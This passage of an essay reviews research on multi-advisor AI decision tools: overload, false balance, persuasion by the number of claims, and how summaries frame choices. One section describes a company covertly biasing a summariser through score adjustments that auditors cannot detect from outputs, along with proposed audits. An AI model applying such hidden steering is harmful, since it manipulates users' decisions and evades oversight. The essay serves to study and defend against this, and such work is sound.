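A defender of user control could accept that such control doesn't broaden what people see, but argue that the choice is still theirs. If the accountant wants to hear only the case for leaving, perhaps an assistant shouldn't make her listen to the case for staying.

That reply is convincing only if she knows what she has chosen. In some of their studies, Leung and Urminsky asked people whether they had worded their searches to confirm a belief. Only 5–11% said they had, and the effects remained when the researchers excluded them. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) also suggests that people may select what they see by how they word their prompts, without realising it. The reply is therefore weak when her question happens to be one-sided, but stronger when she sets a labelled slider, particularly one that shows her where the recommendation would change.

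But even weights she sets deliberately may not reflect her own priorities. If she sets them after reading the assistant's answer about the raise, they may reflect the assistant's framing, as a choice made after its first answer might. The app would then apply that framing to every later answer and present it as her preference. Researchers could test this by comparing the weights people set before any advice, after an answer that emphasizes growth, and after one that emphasizes security.

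Weakening the assistant's influence is also a different aim from helping her make a better-informed choice. If she fixes her weights before seeing any advice, the order of the assistant's paragraphs may stop affecting her decision, and the framing gap could fall to zero, but she might still never learn about the pension penalty. A broader answer could include the penalty and change her decision, which would increase the assistant's influence but leave her better informed.

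An experiment should therefore measure the framing gap and also ask people what they know about the penalty. Like the debate test, it should end by letting everyone choose again with the full details. If the accountant still wanted the job, hearing only one side would have made little difference to her choice. If she changed her mind, she would have controlled the answer through the settings but still made a choice that she wouldn't have made with all the facts.

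## Overload, false balance and dependence on a summary

Panels, debates, critics, omission lists and sliders all give the accountant more work, and may do so without reducing the assistant's influence on her. She may get more material than she can use, or read only the parts that suit her. Equal space for both sides can make a lopsided question look evenly balanced, and a long list of claims may persuade her by its length alone. If she asks for a summary to avoid these problems, whoever writes it can frame the decision again.

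### When more material makes decisions worse

*The Concept of Information Overload* (Eppler and Mengis, 2004) reviewed research from management, accounting and marketing. The usual account in that literature is that decisions improve with more information up to a point and then get worse.

Research on choice overload tests the narrower question of whether extra options make people less satisfied or more likely to put off choosing. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero (0.02 standard deviations), although the results varied widely. *Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) combined 99 results and argued that the average hides the conditions under which overload appears. Overload is more likely when the options are hard to compare, when the task is difficult, when people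 don't know what they want, and when they want to decide with little effort. The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because an effect can be large in some experiments and still average close to zero.

The accountant meets at least two of these conditions. She has to compare pay next year with a pension decades away, and she may not know how much security matters to her. But most of these experiments gave people more products to choose from, whereas a panel mainly gives her more arguments about the same two jobs. The findings apply more directly if the advisors also propose new options, such as a counter-offer, a later start date and three other employers.

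There is less direct evidence about AI advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which one interface showed several treatments to consider. Of the 158 people who left comments, six described confusion or discomfort when the AI suggested divergent treatments, and five of those six had used that interface. One wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." Twenty-three commenters disliked an interface that listed treatments to avoid, because they wanted to know what to do. People may dislike a critic that only raises objections for the same reason.

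*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports workload ratings from group discussions. Average mental demand was 3.44 without AI, 3.75 when an AI added counterarguments and 3.83 when an AI acted as a mediator. Both increases are about a fifth of the standard deviation. The junior members, whom the system was meant to support, reported a larger rise in time pressure, from 3.92 without AI to 4.92 with mediation.

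Small demands on people's effort can add up when they face them every day. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites a study of radiologists by Lebovitz and colleagues. In two of the three departments, the radiologists found engaging with AI recommendations so demanding that they stopped using them in their final judgements. All these results concern effort and use of the advice, so they can't show whether anyone was less influenced by framing.

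### Reading both sides, or only one

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, tested how people respond to mixed evidence. They recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it, and gave each student one study suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Students found the study that supported their own view more convincing, and after reading both, they reported that their views had become more extreme.

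If that were the normal response, showing the accountant both sides could entrench whatever she already preferred. But the students were reporting how their own attitudes had changed, which people may judge poorly. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) ran three survey experiments, including one on the death penalty, and found no evidence that opposing information pushed people further towards their original views. Someone can judge an opposing study harshly and still move a little towards its conclusion. Polarization therefore seems a weaker objection to plural advice than the possibility that she never reads the other side.

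Experiments can hide that possibility by making people read everything. Tsuchiya and Baba showed their advisors' answers one at a time and had participants identify the features each advisor had stressed, a test that a careers app can't give its users after every answer.

Suppose each of five advisors has a 30% chance of mentioning the penalty for leaving the accountant's pension scheme early, independently of the others. If she reads all five answers, her chance of learning about the penalty is $1 - 0.7^5 = 83\%$. If she reads only two, it is $1 - 0.7^2 = 51\%$, and adding more advisors would not raise it. It could be lower if she picks the two answers that sound most enthusiastic about the software job.

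### Equal space for unequal evidence

A debate gives each side the same number of turns, even if nearly all the evidence is on one side. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) told participants how many experts on a panel took each side of various issues. Participants who also read comments from one expert on each side perceived less agreement among the experts overall, and distinguished less clearly between issues the experts mostly agreed on and issues that divided them.

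This is a problem for the most obvious remedy, showing the weight of evidence beside the arguments. Koehler's participants already had the full count, and the paired comments still distorted their impression of it. The experiments measured how much agreement people perceived and whether they thought it was enough to guide policy. They did not measure how much people relied on an advisor or how much one advisor's framing moved a decision.

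*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries made polarized online discussions look balanced. Displaying the percentage of commenters who agreed, however, made people conform more to the majority. A figure such as "four of five advisors recommend this" could likewise lead people to follow the majority too readily.

It would be safer to attach the weight to a specific factual claim. If two debaters dispute whether the software company will survive, the app can state above their arguments that 60% of similar firms last five years, with the source. It can't do the same for whether security matters more than pay, because that depends on the accountant. Equal space is also less misleading on that question, since there is no expert consensus to distort.

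### Persuasion by volume

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied 76,977 people in the UK. Each participant talked to one of 19 language models that the researchers had told to change the participant's opinion on a political issue. Differences in the number of fact-checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions, and 75% among models whose developers had done the final training.

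The researchers also compared eight persuasion strategies. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts, compared with 78% of the time with other instructions. A longer answer can therefore be more persuasive but less reliable.

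The inaccurate claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. Telling a model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive, and inaccurate claims had no detectable additional effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found in their 2026 experiments that people felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

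How much a designer should worry about volume depends on why it persuades. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three explanations, which their data can't separate: each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument a particular person cares about, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. In the first two cases, the accountant is responding to the contents of the claims, though some may be false. In the third, she is using a shortcut, which is one of the signs of overload.

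A plural display could cancel some of this effect by giving both sides the same number of claims, though equal word counts wouldn't guarantee equal numbers of claims. Suppose the advisor who favours the city's driving charge makes 25 claims and the advisor who opposes it makes 10. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra 15 would give the first advisor an advantage of $15 \times 0.3 = 4.5$ points. This is a rough guide, because the estimate comes from conversations with a single persuader and concerns opinions, not framing.

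The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. That may be reassuring for political opinions, but the accountant will probably answer the software company within a week or two.

### The summary becomes the advisor

An accountant with five long answers and an evening to decide will probably ask for a summary. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about debated health issues to measure how much a summary's framing can matter. Some pages had an AI summary stressing benefits, some had one stressing harms, and a control group's pages had no summary.

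The experiment had opposing frames and a control group, so it measured both the framing gap and displacement. The table shows them in points on the researchers' rating scales.

| Outcome | Benefit summary, compared with none | Harm summary, compared with none | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.38 | −0.40 | 0.77 |
| Intention to act | +0.15 | −0.35 | 0.49 |
| Support for a policy | +0.06 | −0.34 | 0.40 |

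The gap in attitudes is about half a standard deviation. The benefit summaries did not significantly change intentions or policy support. The two kinds of summary differed in the points they made as well as in emphasis, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wording. It also measured stated intentions rather than behavior.

The gap in attitudes was about 0.4 points larger when the summary was at the top of the page rather than in the middle, but this difference was statistically significant only for the harm summaries. Placement had no significant effect on intentions or policy support.

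Wang and colleagues tested the effect of reading order more directly. They asked 278 people to judge four Amazon products as possible purchases for a friend. Participants read a product description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or the reviews themselves, and then the other, rating the product after each stage. Some summaries were real, while others had the same structure but the opposite opinion.

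The summary had more influence when people read it before the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second, and when the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. The original text can therefore correct a misleading summary, provided people read it. But participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summary sometimes influenced them more. The accountant may likewise believe that she based her decision on the advisors' answers when the summary influenced it more.

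### What summaries lose

Summaries tend to lose points that only a few advisors make, which is a serious weakness for a panel. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 opinions from public deliberation and found that their summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), citing Zhu and colleagues, reports that such summaries also depend on the order of the contributions.

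Suppose a summariser keeps any consideration that at least two of the accountant's five advisors mention and drops the rest. With the same 30% chance for each advisor, the probability that exactly one mentions the pension penalty is $5 \times 0.3 \times 0.7^4 = 36\%$. Her chance of learning about it is therefore:

| What she reads | Chance of learning about the penalty |
|---|---|
| All five answers | 83% |
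| Two answers, chosen at random | 51% |
| A summary that drops points made by only one advisor | 47% |

She would do slightly better to read two answers and ignore the other three. The reason to consult different advisors is that one may raise a point the others miss, and a summary based on agreement removes those points.

Summaries can also change a text's tone. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) compared news interviews and product reviews with summaries by four models. About 22% of the summaries had a different tone (positive, neutral or negative) from the original. Most of these changes were to or from neutral. No model reversed the tone, from positive to negative or vice versa, in more than 4% of its summaries of either kind of text.

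The models in that comparison were mostly small and are now old, but models that write better may not solve the problem. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, examined one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems. Larger models such as GPT-4 often had higher rates of framing than the human-written summaries. For an article about meat in South Africa, the human-written summary listed the animals whose meat had been sold as burgers and sausages, while one system's summary described "a growing scandal".

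Some framing is hard to avoid when summarizing a whole article in one sentence, and about 53% of the human summaries of political news were framed. These models are also no longer current. Both comparisons examined only text, so they don't show how much the changes influenced readers.

### Steering that the output doesn't reveal

A company could also bias its summariser deliberately. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, explains how it could do so without retraining the model or adding instructions that a user might discover. A language model gives every possible next word a score, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks a word. The company can adjust the scores just before that choice:

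$$P'(w) \propto P(w)\,e^{\lambda s(w)},$$

where $P(w)$ is the word's original probability, $s(w)$ is how much the company favours it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment.

Suppose a summariser is equally likely to open with the accountant's raise or her pension. If the company adds 0.85 to the score for the raise, the odds of opening with it increase from 1 to $e^{0.85} \approx 2.3$, so the probability increases from 50% to 70%. The summariser still opens with the pension three times in ten, and every statement in the summary can still be true.

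Another company's model might open with the raise 70% of the time because of its training. Camargo proves that nobody can distinguish such systems from their outputs alone, because some adjustment to the scores can exactly reproduce any pattern of outputs that the original model could produce, however rarely. An auditor who finds a bias therefore doesn't know whether it came from the training, a hidden instruction, the documents supplied to the model or a last-minute adjustment.

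The accountant has a more basic problem, because she sees only one summary. An auditor would need about 50 summaries of the same answers to distinguish a 70% chance of opening with the raise from a 50% chance, and would also need a reason to treat 50% as fair. Camargo stresses that the paper shows what is technically possible, not that major providers do it.

Camargo suggests asking a system to compare brand A with brand B and then brand B with brand A, to see whether it keeps favouring one. For a panel, an auditor could shuffle the advisors' answers and check whether the same consideration still comes first in the summary. Camargo also proposes that companies run their models in secure hardware that signs a record of the exact model, adjustments and code used. This record could show that the declared system produced the summary, but someone would still have to judge whether that system was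 fair.

### Shorter displays and safer summaries

The simplest remedy for overload is to limit the number of advisors. Tests of this are fairly encouraging, since panels of five were no more accurate than panels of three. But three advisors can still write 2,000 words each, so a designer may also need to limit the length of their responses.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the closest test of a length limit when they held an AI persuader to the pace of human debaters. Its average message fell from 294 words to 55, and it waited about 92 seconds before replying. It made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. The researchers changed length and speed together, so shorter messages may not explain the whole drop in persuasion. People also felt they had learned less, which suggests that shorter answers may leave out some useful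 information.

Another way to save space is to show only the points where the advisors disagree. Tsuchiya and Baba propose two similar designs. The system could line up the advisors' reasons for comparison, or it could let the AIs debate first and then show a structured list of pros and cons. Tsuchiya and Baba did not test either design, and they warn that too much filtering could hide contrasting views.

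A display limited to disagreements also leaves out the facts that all the advisors agree on. If all five tell the accountant that she would lose 45,000 in pension rights, the most important fact in her decision doesn't appear on the screen. A short list of agreed facts above the disagreements would fix this and make the advisors look less divided.

Staged disclosure spreads the reading out. The accountant could first see two sentences from each advisor, then open any full answer, and read the summary last. The experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues partly support this order, because a summary had less influence when it came after the original reviews or lower on the page. But in both, the researchers decided what appeared and where. People in Kornowicz's experiment made only superficial use of evidence they had to click for, so many users may read only the first two sentences.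 Those sentences should include each advisor's main reason as well as its recommendation.

The advisors could also check the summary before the accountant sees it. The summariser would send a draft to each advisor, which could name one consideration that the draft had dropped or misrepresented. The summariser would then have to correct the draft or print the objection. If only one advisor had mentioned the pension penalty and the draft dropped it, that advisor could restore it this way. If every advisor caught such omissions, the accountant's chance of learning about the penalty would rise from 47% back to 83%.

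Under this procedure, each advisor checks its own points, so none is responsible for what the summary puts first. If every advisor gets the same space, false balance returns. Alessa and colleagues tried a related method that divides the source into three parts and gives each about a third of the summary. They single it out as a promising way to stop models from concentrating on the beginning of the source, but it gives the parts equal space even when one deserves more attention. If one company runs the summariser and all the advisors, a hidden adjustment could affect the checks as well as the summary.

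Researchers could test whether having advisors check a summary reduces the summariser's influence. Everyone would get the same five answers, but half the draft summaries would stress growth and half would stress security. The advisors would correct half the drafts of each kind. Any difference in decisions between the two framings would then come from the summariser, and researchers could compare that difference with and without corrections to see how much of the influence the corrections removed.
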